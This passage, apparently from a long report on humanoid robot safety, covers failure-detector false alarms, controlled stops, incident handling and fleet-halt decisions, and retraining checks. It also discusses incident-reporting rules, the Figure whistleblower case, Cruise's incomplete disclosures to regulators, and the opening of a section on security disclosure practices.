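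*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports the average time to detection as a fraction of the longest run, and warns that a detector can score well on it by flagging everything immediately. If the fraction is 0.4 and the longest run takes 30 seconds, the alarm sounds after 12 seconds on average. But if the robot's hand opens at second 11 and drops a crate from a height of one metre, the crate lands in under half a second, before an alarm at second 12. A warehouse would need to know how often the alarm leaves enough time to stop the robot, which the average doesn't measure.

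Two of these studies, the surgical one and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measured detection on recorded runs. The recordings show when an alarm would have sounded, but not whether stopping the robot at that moment would have prevented the harm, because nobody stopped it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a humanoid moves 960 crates a day, and one move in 1,000 goes dangerously wrong. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous moves and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. These are the results for 100,000 moves:

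| | Moves | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, which is less than 2%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of moves is dangerous, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of normal moves, the chance that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory, because researchers collect many failures for testing. The surgical-robot study used 20 successful runs for each simulated task and 20 failed runs for each type of failure. With equal numbers of successes and failures, 95% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

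In the warehouse, each robot raises about 48 false alarms a day and slightly less than one true alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, 20 robots take up 32 hours of staff time a day, and staff will soon stop responding. To make even half the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%. The threshold method described above needs about 1,100 successful calibration runs to reach that rate, instead of 19, and a stricter threshold will also miss more real failures.

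It's easier to make false alarms less disruptive. If an alarm only slows the arm for five seconds, 48 of them add up to four minutes of slower operation a day. The robot can then stop fully if a second detector also flags the move. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 dangerous moves and about 250 normal ones, so about a quarter of the full stops would be justified. Independence is doubtful if both detectors use the same camera. The 19 dangerous moves that don't trigger a full stop are a reason to keep the person scanner and force limits running whatever the detectors report.

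*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for every monitored condition, the response, its deadline and who confirms it. It also suggests watching for gradual changes. A robot that needed one attempt per grasp last week and needs three this week may be wearing out, even if no single run sets off an alarm.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Many industrial arms have brakes that springs close and an electric current holds open. Cutting the power locks the joints almost at once, and because the arm is bolted to the floor, it stays where it is. A gripper that holds parts by suction may still drop them. An immediate power cut is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power and switches off once it is still. In a category 2 stop, it also brakes under power, but the motors stay on.

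A standing humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. If it loses power, it may fold at the knees or topple, depending on its joints and what it was doing, and people nearby can't be sure which way it will go. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. The fall might take a second or two, which gives someone kneeling beside it little time to get away. Brakes in the joints don't solve this, because a robot with locked legs can still tip over.

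A controlled stop keeps the balance controller running until the robot no longer needs it:

1. The arms stop pushing, and a hand that is gripping a person lets go.
2. The robot puts any raised foot down and steadies itself.
3. It sets its load down on the nearest clear surface.
4. It kneels or sits.
5. The motors switch off.

The right sequence depends on the task. A robot that is helping a patient stand up should keep supporting the patient until a nurse takes over, and one holding a pan of hot oil shouldn't kneel until it has put the pan down.

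A controlled stop relies on the balance controller, which may be what has failed. The two H1s that thrashed in 2025 probably would not have sat down when commanded to. So the robot also needs separate hardware that cuts the power if the controlled stop takes too long. With a five-second limit, a robot that strikes out twice a second could still land ten blows. The hardware should also cut the power immediately if any joint moves faster than a controlled stop ever requires. This will occasionally make a working robot fall over, for example when it swings an arm quickly to catch its balance. The maker has to set the speed limit by comparing injuries from blows with injuries from falls, and it can measure both on dummies.

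Humans cannot react quickly enough to prevent harm from a robot's fast movements, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves these hazards to automatic protection on the robot. It also points out that an emergency button does little for an operator who lacks the training, time or physical access to use it. A button on the robot's back is out of reach when its arms are swinging. An operator can check for such problems with a drill. While the robot walks with a full load, one person shouts, a colleague presses the button, and a third person times how long the robot takes to stop.

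### People first, then evidence

Once the robot is still, everyone except the helpers should stay further away than its height plus the length of its arm. Until it is sitting or lying down with its power off, a helper should approach only if the injured person can't move away. Staff also need to know how to free someone from a robot hand that stays closed when the power is off, because turning the robot back on to open the hand would let the same policy control it again.

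Once nobody is in danger, the shift leader saves the recording and photographs the scene before anyone tidies up. Damaged parts go in a labelled bag. Automatic updates should be blocked, because a robot that downloads new weights overnight no longer runs the policy that was involved in the incident. Witnesses should write down what they saw before they watch the video or discuss the incident with each other. Pulling the robot's battery before saving the recording may erase data that the recorder still holds in memory. If the battery is smoking, though, people should leave it alone, even if the data is lost.

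### Grading severity, and the refrigerator at Figure

The company should grade each incident both for the harm it caused and for the harm it could easily have caused, and use the second grade to set the urgency of its response. When an arm bruises a tall worker's shoulder, the same movement could have hit a shorter colleague in the face, and it still could if the robot repeats it.

Near misses are the best test of whether a company does this. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, described one in a lawsuit filed on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for Northern California. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee, narrowly missing them and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Figure denies his allegations.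 A spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The actual harm in the refrigerator incident was a damaged appliance, but the incident belongs in the highest grade for plausible harm, particularly if another of Gruendel's claims is correct. He says he ran impact tests in July 2025 and calculated that the robot hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

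Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint as alleging that Figure had no formal "incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes for the robots" when Gruendel joined. Gruendel says he later worried that near misses were going untracked. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel set up a survey in which workers could report injuries and near misses anonymously, but that some brought their concerns directly to him. A survey like that can reveal that people are frightened, but it's a poor substitute for an incident log, because an investigator needs the time of the incident and the robot's number soon enough to save the recording. If Figure did log near misses in those months, it could easily refute this part of the complaint by producing the log in court.

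Accounts of the emergency stop differ. According to Gizmodo, Figure allegedly supported and then more or less abandoned an effort to add a stop button for the robots in its workplace. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* alleges that certification of the stop was dropped and that employees stood near robots without reliable stop controls. A button can work without a certificate, so the allegation about certification doesn't establish that the robots had no stop. If true, it would mean that nobody independent had checked how often the stop fails.

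Gruendel also alleges that Figure's safety plan helped persuade two investors and that the company "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He says the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, adds that the safety team allegedly hadn't approved the removal. Companies can have good reasons to change safety plans, for instance when a test shows that a feature doesn't work. A written reason and a signature from the head of safety would let an outsider tell such a change from the kind Gruendel describes.

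Some of the evidence about Gruendel conflicts. In June 2025 he publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery, and in July he received a raise and a favourable review. Figure dismissed him on 2 September. According to the lawsuit, the company cited a "change in business direction", but its spokesperson later gave a different reason.

The suit is about the dismissal, so a jury could decide for either side without determining what happened at the refrigerator or how close the fist came. As DDG explains, California law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. It also presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses an employee within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can rebut this. The available coverage dates from around the time of the filing and reports no ruling, settlement or formal answer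 from Figure, so it is unclear where the case stands now.

### When one event should halt every robot

The operator should stop its own robots of the same type straight away, since it can restart them in an hour. Halting the whole fleet is a bigger decision, which the manufacturer has to make before anyone knows the cause.

The figures in this example are invented. The fleet from the staged-release example has 2,000 humanoids, which together work 32,000 hours a day. On the first day of a new policy version, one of them seriously injures a worker, and finding the cause will take three days. If the policy is to blame and the injury rate stays the same, keeping the fleet running during that time will lead to about three more serious injuries. The company puts the cost of each injury at $2 million, including compensation, lost sales and the harm itself, and loses $20 for every hour a robot stands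 still.

| | All robots share the fault | Only this robot has it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running for three days | About 3 more serious injuries, $6 million | No cost |
| Halt for three days | $1.92 million | $1.92 million, wasted |

On these figures, halting is cheaper if the chance of a shared fault is above 32%. More generally, let $q$ be that chance, $r$ the number of harmful events per robot-hour if the fault is shared, $C$ the cost of one event and $c$ the cost of an hour's standstill. The company should halt if

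$$q \times r \times C > c.$$

The size of the fleet and the length of the investigation don't affect the comparison between the two costs, because they increase both equally. A maker with 2,000 robots therefore can't argue that its size makes a halt too expensive.

The weak point is the estimate of $r$, because one event isn't enough to estimate a rate precisely. One injury in 32,000 hours is compatible with a true rate from a fortieth of that to more than five times as high. If the injury had come after 100 days without incident, the estimate would be 100 times lower, and continuing to operate would look better under the formula. Continuing would be wrong if something had changed that morning, such as the lighting or the type of box.

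A second objection is that the calculation weighs the company's money against other people's bones. The worker beside the next robot gains nothing from the $1.92 million. A better rule for practice puts the burden of proof on the maker. It should halt every robot with the same policy if

- the event seriously injured someone, or easily could have
- the policy or other shared software may have commanded the movement
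- engineers have no restriction, already tested, that would keep people out of harm's way.

The halt ends if the maker can show that the cause, such as a snapped cable or a person with a remote control, was confined to one robot or site. The formula is a reasonable guide for less serious events.

Restrictions deserve more attention than they usually get. If closing the aisles to people while robots work costs $5 per robot-hour and prevents nine in ten injuries, three days of closure would cost $480,000 and leave an expected 0.3 serious injuries if the robots share the fault. That is far better than letting the robots keep running without the restriction, and the maker can test the restriction long before an incident.

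A halt has its own dangers. The command has to start a controlled stop on each robot, or 2,000 humanoids might fall over at once. People will have to lift the boxes while the robots are stopped, and some will hurt their backs. If every report of a near miss halts the fleet, sites will stop reporting near misses. The maker should tell its customers in advance which events lead to a halt, and watch whether reports drop after a halt.

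### Why retraining on the failed case proves little

If a developer finds a failure in the recording, adds that scene to the training data and retrains, the new policy may learn only what to do in that one scene. A successful rerun of the scene therefore doesn't show that the problem is solved.

Suppose the robot swung its arm into a worker because it misjudges people who stand partly behind a rack. Engineers can build 60 variations of the scene with dummies, changing the dummy's height, the light and the rack's position. They retrain the policy on 30 and keep the other 30 hidden from the training team. The old policy hits the dummy in 12 of the hidden scenes. If the retrained policy passes the original scene every time but still hits the dummy in 9 of the hidden ones, retraining has hardly helped.

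It is essential to run the old policy on the same test as the new one. If the old policy also passes, the test doesn't reproduce the fault, and the new policy's pass isn't evidence of a fix. Rare faults require many runs. If the old policy fails in one run out of 200, the new one needs about 600 clean runs, by the rule of three, before anyone can be reasonably sure that it is better.

The retrained policy also needs regression tests on its other skills, and its failure detector needs a new threshold because the old one came from the old policy's successful runs. A detector that reads the network's internal activity may flag every run by the new policy as abnormal or, worse, flag none of them.

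Retraining may also address the wrong cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against blaming only the component that made the final visible error, because supervision, integration and management decisions may all have contributed. In the rack example, investigators should ask why the arm swung, why the person scanner didn't stop it, and why somebody was standing behind the rack. Perhaps the shift leader had reduced the scanner's range because it kept stopping the robots during busy hours. Retraining the policy would leave the scanner's range reduced. Moving the rack would take an afternoon and would also protect people from the next fault, so a company that can do both should move the rack first.

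Work resumes only when a named person who has seen the test results decides that it can. The corrected policy then goes through a staged release like any other new version. The company should lift restrictions one at a time so that, if near misses return, it can tell which restriction had been preventing them.

### A bruise at 10:00

A warehouse runs 20 of the maker's 2,000 humanoids. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, one turns with a box in its hands, and its forearm hits a worker on the upper arm. She says she's fine. A colleague presses the stop button, and the robot puts down the box and kneels.

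By 10:05, she should be sitting well away from the robot with a first-aider. The shift leader has saved the last few minutes of data, checked that the robot has switched itself off, and put tape around it. The other 19 robots have set down their boxes and are sitting too. Somebody has called the maker's emergency number. Nobody has restarted anything, and the staff don't need to explain the cause yet.

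By 12:00, the warehouse has blocked updates on the robot and collected photographs, the names of everyone who was in the aisle and a written account from each. Its safety manager grades the event as minor by actual harm but serious by plausible harm, because somebody bending down would have been hit in the face. The maker has replayed the recording and found that the policy commanded the movement. In 40 of 1,000 replays with new random numbers, the arm swings out the same way. The maker has no tested restriction for turning with a box, so it orders a controlled stop for the whole fleet and tells every customer why.

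By 10:00 the next day, a doctor has looked at the worker's arm, since bruises and swelling can take hours to develop. Somebody has checked which authorities the companies must notify, and by when. The maker has searched the fleet's logs for the same swing and found it 11 times in the past week, or about once every 20,000 robot-hours. Nobody was in reach any of those times, so the customers had 11 unnoticed near misses or something close to them. Robots may start work again in aisles that operators can close to people. The investigators have learned that the warehouse moved a packing table in March, which put workers inside the robots' turning space.

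By the thirtieth day, the warehouse has moved the table back. The maker has retrained the policy, tested it on scenes that the training team never saw, and run it for 20 days on 200 robots in closed aisles, a total of 64,000 hours without a swing. If the retraining had changed nothing, about three swings would be expected in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be only 4%. The maker's head of safety can now approve the new version for the next group of robots, still in closed aisles, and set the date and conditions for letting people back in. Before people return, someone goes through the findings with the worker who was hit and asks her whether the new floor markings match where people walk.

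## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

If a robot bruises a warehouse worker in the United States, there may be no authority that anyone has to notify. The employer doesn't have to report a bruise, and the federal workplace rules apply to employers, not to the makers of their machines. In the earlier example, the maker halted 2,000 robots, found that the policy had swung an arm out 11 times in a week, and retrained the policy. The maker could probably have done all of this without telling any American authority.

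### Who must report what, and how fast

Which rule applies depends on where the robot works and who got hurt, and rarely on whether a learned policy was in control.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces (OSHA) | Employer | An employee dies, enters hospital for treatment, or loses an eye or body part | 8 hours for a death, otherwise 24 | Yes, later |
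| US consumer products (CPSC) | Maker, importer, distributor, retailer | Information that points to a dangerous defect, even without an injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Rarely, unless there is a recall |
| US medical devices (FDA) | Maker and hospital | Death or serious injury; for makers, also malfunctions that could cause one | Makers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | Mostly |
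| US automated vehicles (NHTSA) | Companies named in an order | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | Yes, with redactions |
| EU consumer products | Maker | Accident that kills somebody or seriously harms their health | Without undue delay | Only warnings and recalls |
| EU machinery, from 20 January 2027 | Maker | A machine that breaks the rules and poses a risk | Immediately | Only warnings and recalls |
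| EU high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Provider | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others | 15 days; 10 for a death | No |
| China, consumer products | Maker and sellers | A product that has caused or could cause death or serious injury | 2 working days | Only recalls |

OSHA, the American workplace regulator, has a narrower reporting rule than the table suggests. According to eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, an employer must report a hospitalization only if a hospital admits the employee for treatment within 24 hours of the accident. An overnight stay for observation alone doesn't count, and the rule doesn't cover injuries to visitors.

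The consumer rule is the broadest. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) advises companies to report when in doubt, and a company can deny in its report that the product is defective. Companies must not wait for somebody to get hurt. CPSC (2019), the agency's interpretation of the law, gives the example of a garage fan that fails to switch on when carbon monoxide builds up. The fan is defective even if nobody knows why it fails. By the same reasoning, a maker would probably have to report a home robot that sometimes carries a knife past a toddler's face, even if its engineers can't explain what the network did.

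NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) would be a good model for reporting humanoid incidents, although NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, covers only vehicles built mainly for public roads. The order applies if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by handing control to a person at the last moment. The deadline runs from when the company first hears an allegation, even if the allegation comes from the press and the company hasn't checked it. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

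The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines, shown in the table, that depend on the kind of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also lists a two-day limit for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't cover near misses. The 2026 amendment postponed the reporting duty to the two dates in the table, the later one for AI built into regulated products. The duty, like the Act's logging rule, may never apply to a humanoid that only carries boxes.

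China introduced an identity register for humanoids in 2026. Tying each robot to a maker and a model would help investigators after an incident like the one in Chengdu, where the maker's name never became public. But the register would collect incidents only if someone were required to enter them, and it is unclear whether anyone is. The Chinese rule in the table dates from 2020 and may not apply to robots hired out for shows.

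### A broken wrist, a bruised child and a near miss

Suppose a robot breaks a warehouse worker's wrist, and the hospital puts it in a cast and sends her home. Another robot bruises a child at a show. A third drops a knife beside a toddler in a kitchen but hurts nobody.

| Event | United States | European Union | Likely public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist | Employer notes it in its injury log, with no urgent report | Depends on national workplace rules | Perhaps a line in yearly injury data |
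| Bruised child | No report, unless the bruise points to a defect in a consumer product | Probably no report | A video, if somebody filmed it |
| Near miss at home | Maker reports, if it hears of the event and it points to a dangerous defect | Maker reports, if it concludes that the robot is dangerous | None without a warning or recall |

If a surgeon had admitted the worker to operate on the wrist, her employer would have had to call OSHA within 24 hours. The same robot movement may therefore lead to a report or not, depending on how the hospital treats the fracture. Larger American warehouses also send OSHA details of their recorded injuries each year, and OSHA publishes much of this data. A broken wrist might appear there months later, though probably without the version of the robot's policy.

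The case of the bruised child leaves the fewest records. The show's operator has no duty to report injuries to visitors under these federal rules, and a bruise is too minor for the European ones. The kick in Urumqi became known because somebody filmed it. An American parent could file a complaint on the CPSC's public website, SaferProducts.gov, if the robot counts as a consumer product and the parent knows which robot it was.

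Of the three events, only the knife incident could require an American maker to report to the CPSC within a day, although it caused no injury. The report would stay confidential, because the CPSC may publish it only in a few cases, such as a legal complaint, a settlement or the maker's consent. Another family with the same robot would not hear about the incident until a recall, and the maker may never hear about it unless the parents tell the company.

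### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of the driverless taxi mentioned earlier, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver who had hit her first fled the scene.

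Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video without commentary, but a poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Journalists saw a shorter clip that also ended before the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

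Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

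| Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
| Recall of the software in 950 cars | The decision to pull over |
| Suspension of the driverless permits in California, 24 October 2023 | Both: the department called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety |
| $112,500 to California's utilities commission | The incomplete account |
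| $1.5 million to NHTSA | The incomplete reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine | The false report |

The penalties for the incomplete account come to $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement. The loss of trust probably cost Cruise more. It stopped its driverless cars across the country on 26 October, its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. It never resumed the driverless service. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. We can't attribute the end of the service solely to Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, because California might have suspended the company even if it had been candid, and General Motors gave the cost of expanding and growing competition as its reasons for ending the funding.

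The omission also put other people at risk, because the rest of the fleet kept driving for more than three weeks with software that could make the same mistake. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even if its cars drove a million miles in those weeks, the chance of another such crash was at most about 10%. Regulators couldn't weigh this small risk without knowing about the fault.

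NHTSA has since replaced the one-day deadline that applied at the time with a five-day one. This gives an honest company more time to understand a crash, but it doesn't make a company describe the worst part of what it knows. A longer deadline wouldn't have helped in Cruise's case, because its staff knew the facts before the meetings.

### What counts of incidents can and cannot show

Without official reports, researchers use databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which draw largely on the press. These databases help researchers learn that a type of failure exists. For example, a test planner who reads about the kick in Urumqi can add injury to spectators to the hazard list.

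Incident databases are much less useful for working out how often something happens. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that most entries are news events, so the total is only a rough count of news events. Suppose robots injure 100 people in warehouses and 10 at shows. If the press covers one in 100 of the warehouse injuries but half of those at shows, because audiences film them on their phones, the database will contain one warehouse injury and five show injuries, and shows will look like the main problem.

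Mandatory reporting reduces this bias, but as with the humanoid injuries, the counts mean little without operating hours. A maker with 12 injuries in 3 million hours has a rate of 4 per million hours, while one with 3 injuries in 100,000 hours has a rate of 30, more than seven times as high despite a quarter as many injuries. Including operating hours doesn't correct for underreporting, either. If two makers each have 20 injuries in the same number of hours, and one reports 18 while the other reports 4, the maker that reports more honestly will appear to have the higher injury rate.

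NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the agency's crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports because of the extra work, though it can request mileage in an investigation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticizes the amended order for doing too little about underreporting.

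The order also covers only crashes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter in which NHTSA warned developers about driverless cars that entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A car that delays an ambulance but hits nothing can contribute to a death without triggering a crash report, so NHTSA must have learned of the pattern from other sources. A humanoid that blocks a fire exit could likewise contribute to a death without a collision to report.

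### Do real incidents lead to reports?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database with duties in the AI Act, European data-protection law and a voluntary American framework. They found no evidence of a serious-incident report in 82.9% of the cases where they thought the duty to file one applied. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the incidents.

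The 82.9% is better evidence of how little the public can see than of how many reports exist, because the study searched for keywords in published accounts and would miss a confidential report to an authority. It also doesn't mean that companies broke the law that often. The cases date from 2020 to 2026, before the postponed high-risk duties took effect, and the database covers incidents around the world.

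The study also found that 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves met or partly met the Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But its measure of monitoring included how an incident came to light, so a large gap was almost inevitable. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies may detect and fix many problems that never become public.

Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports directly from the people who encounter a system. An administrator, such as the maker, a customer or a public body, would gather the reports and act once a pattern emerged. For humanoids, a code printed on the robot could open a form with the robot's identity already filled in. Suppose a robot model normally draws two complaints a month about sudden arm movements. At that rate, seven or more in a month would occur by chance less than once in 200 months, so seven would justify an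 investigation even if each complaint looked trivial on its own. A viral video could also cause such an increase, so someone would have to read the complaints.

Reports from people matter even where automatic monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which 38.3% of the incidents were reported by people rather than by automatic monitors. A robot's sensors may be worse at detecting incidents than a data centre's, because they can miss a person the robot hits.

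### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports an incident gives the injured person's lawyer evidence, tells its rivals about a weakness and may worry its investors. Let $L$ be the expected cost of all this, $p$ the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and $F$ the extra cost if it comes out after the company hid it. Silence is the cheaper choice if

$$p \times F < L.$$

If reporting an incident costs a company $2 million and exposure would cost it $20 million, staying silent saves money on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Exposure is almost certain in a crowded theme park but may be far less likely in a warehouse at night where the only witness works for the company.

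*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews how nine American industries handle incident reports. It finds that people and companies commonly cite fear of liability and legal uncertainty as reasons for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court.

Companies also exploit unclear rules. Wei and Heim describe car makers that told NHTSA a problem wasn't safety-related, and in one case later recalled cars for that same problem. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. A robot rule that exempted "expected contact" would give makers a reason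 to classify more contact as expected.

Investors can encourage or discourage openness about safety. Figure's former head of product safety alleges that the company cut back a safety plan after showing it to investors, which Figure denies. But General Motors, which owned Cruise, would have benefited from learning sooner how Cruise dealt with regulators.

### What has made people speak elsewhere

Aviation lowers $L$, the downside of reporting. Since 1975, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential accounts of near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than the FAA, which regulates aviation. NASA removes the names, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish people, with exceptions such as crimes and accidents. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than 2 million reports, some with information that no other source had.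 They attribute its success partly to the FAA involving the industry early.

Near misses are worth this effort because they are common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, modeled on its aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it ineffective. So confidentiality isn't enough to get companies to participate. Robot makers might behave more like railway companies than airlines, because they compete on new technology and have little experience of sharing failures.

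NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report without losing the lesson, but a useful robot report has to include the model and policy version, which identify the company. Confidentiality would therefore protect a shift leader who reports a near miss better than it protects the maker, which may be desirable. A body with no power to issue fines could take reports from warehouse and theme-park staff, while a regulator separately required makers to report serious injuries. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both learning and punishment, because the fear of a fine discourages the voluntary reports on which learning depends.

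Independent investigators make it harder for companies to hide what happened in an incident. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but can't fine or regulate anybody. Companies cooperate partly because doing so gives them access to its findings. They still have a stake in its conclusions, but they don't decide what the public learns. No equivalent body specializes in robots. If one had investigated the Cruise incident in San Francisco, it would have asked for the company's full video and data on the first day, regardless of what Cruise chose to mention.

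Whistleblower protection also raises $p$. A company that makes or sells consumer products in the United States may not punish an employee for telling the government or the company about what the employee reasonably believes is a violation. This covers an engineer who warns about a home robot, but one who works only on warehouse robots may have to rely on state law or general workplace rules. Even a protected employee can face years in court before getting compensation, so speaking up is still risky.

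The European Union's new product liability directive discourages companies from hiding evidence, because courts can hold a refusal to disclose it against them. The directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a policy can be liable as well as the maker of the robot. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the person shows that it is likely. A maker also remains liable for defects introduced by its later updates.

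The delivery driver with the broken toe could use the directive to obtain the robot's log if his claim was plausible. But companies only have to disclose evidence they already have, and Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Liability therefore works best when companies are also required to keep records.

### How much reporting is too much

Reporting takes time that engineers could spend fixing robots. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work, shared among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. It expects 9,574 reports a year from 110 companies, or about 175 hours of work per company. That is about a month of one employee's time, which is negligible for a car maker but significant for a robotics company with ten employees.

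Reporting near misses as well would multiply the work. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so at two hours per report, they could take 600 hours to report for every harmful event. NHTSA refused to require near-miss reports because of this burden. It also relaxed the reporting of minor crashes because, in its experience, those reports were less likely to provide useful information.

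Duplicate rules waste more time. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread over 22 agencies. A humanoid robot that works in a hospital, travels there in a driverless van and goes home with a patient could face similarly overlapping reporting requirements. A single form that several agencies accept would help. NHTSA has already stopped asking several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information.

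Automatic reporting would save labour but could overwhelm the regulator with false alarms. The failure detector in the earlier example raised about 48 false alarms per robot per day. If each counted as a near miss, a fleet of 2,000 robots would report 96,000 a day, and hardly any would be real. The definition of a near miss would have to rely on an event that people or instruments can check, such as an arm passing within ten centimetres of a person while moving faster than a set speed.

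Publishing unproven allegations can also hurt a company that did nothing wrong. NHTSA accepts this risk and publishes reports every month, while the CPSC keeps most of the reports it receives secret. Regulators could compromise by publishing reports of serious injuries soon after they arrive, marking the cause as unknown, and adding the findings later. The record would then also show if the person with the remote control was responsible, as the museum in Xiangyang admitted was the case there.

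Most of the burden of reporting would go away if the amount of detail required depended on the harm. A maker could report a serious injury within a day or two and report other incidents as monthly totals, along with the number of hours its robots ran and how many of those hours were near people. For a maker with 20 robots, the totals might take an afternoon. A regulator could then ask for the details of one near miss in a hundred, chosen at random, to check whether the maker was counting honestly.

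## What robot makers can take from software security

Most duties to report a robot incident begin when somebody gets hurt, whereas software security has customs for reporting a flaw before anyone has exploited it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. A robot maker can adopt this practice almost unchanged for a flaw in a robot's radio link. It is less clear whether the practice works for a learned policy that sometimes hurts people without any attacker.

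### How security teams handle a flaw

| Part of the process | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Published contact | Finders write to customer service, and no engineer ever sees the report |
| Private report | Attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as the maker |
| Acknowledgement | The finder can't tell whether anybody has read the report |
| Public identifier (CVE) | Companies use different names for the same flaw |
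| Severity score (CVSS) | A company with 200 open flaws doesn't know which to fix first |
| Deadline | The maker keeps the report secret and never fixes the flaw |
| Patch | Devices already sold still have the flaw |
| Advisory | Owners don't know that they need the patch, or what to do until it exists |
| Bounty | The finder could earn more by selling the flaw to an attacker |
| List of flaws under attack | Severity scores don't show which flaws criminals actually use |

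Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a system for numbering security flaws, run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE also lets other organizations assign numbers, including Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group in Texas. A public record can be very short. The entry for CVE-2025-35027, a flaw in Unitree's robots, in the American government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2025) consists mainly of a description, the affected models and a link. According to the entry, all Unitree models use firmware (the software built into a device) derived from the same code. The owner of a Unitree H1 can therefore learn about a flaw that researchers tested on a G1 and a robot dog.

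CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, if the flaw does damage and its effects stay within one component, the score is

$$8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U + 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right],$$

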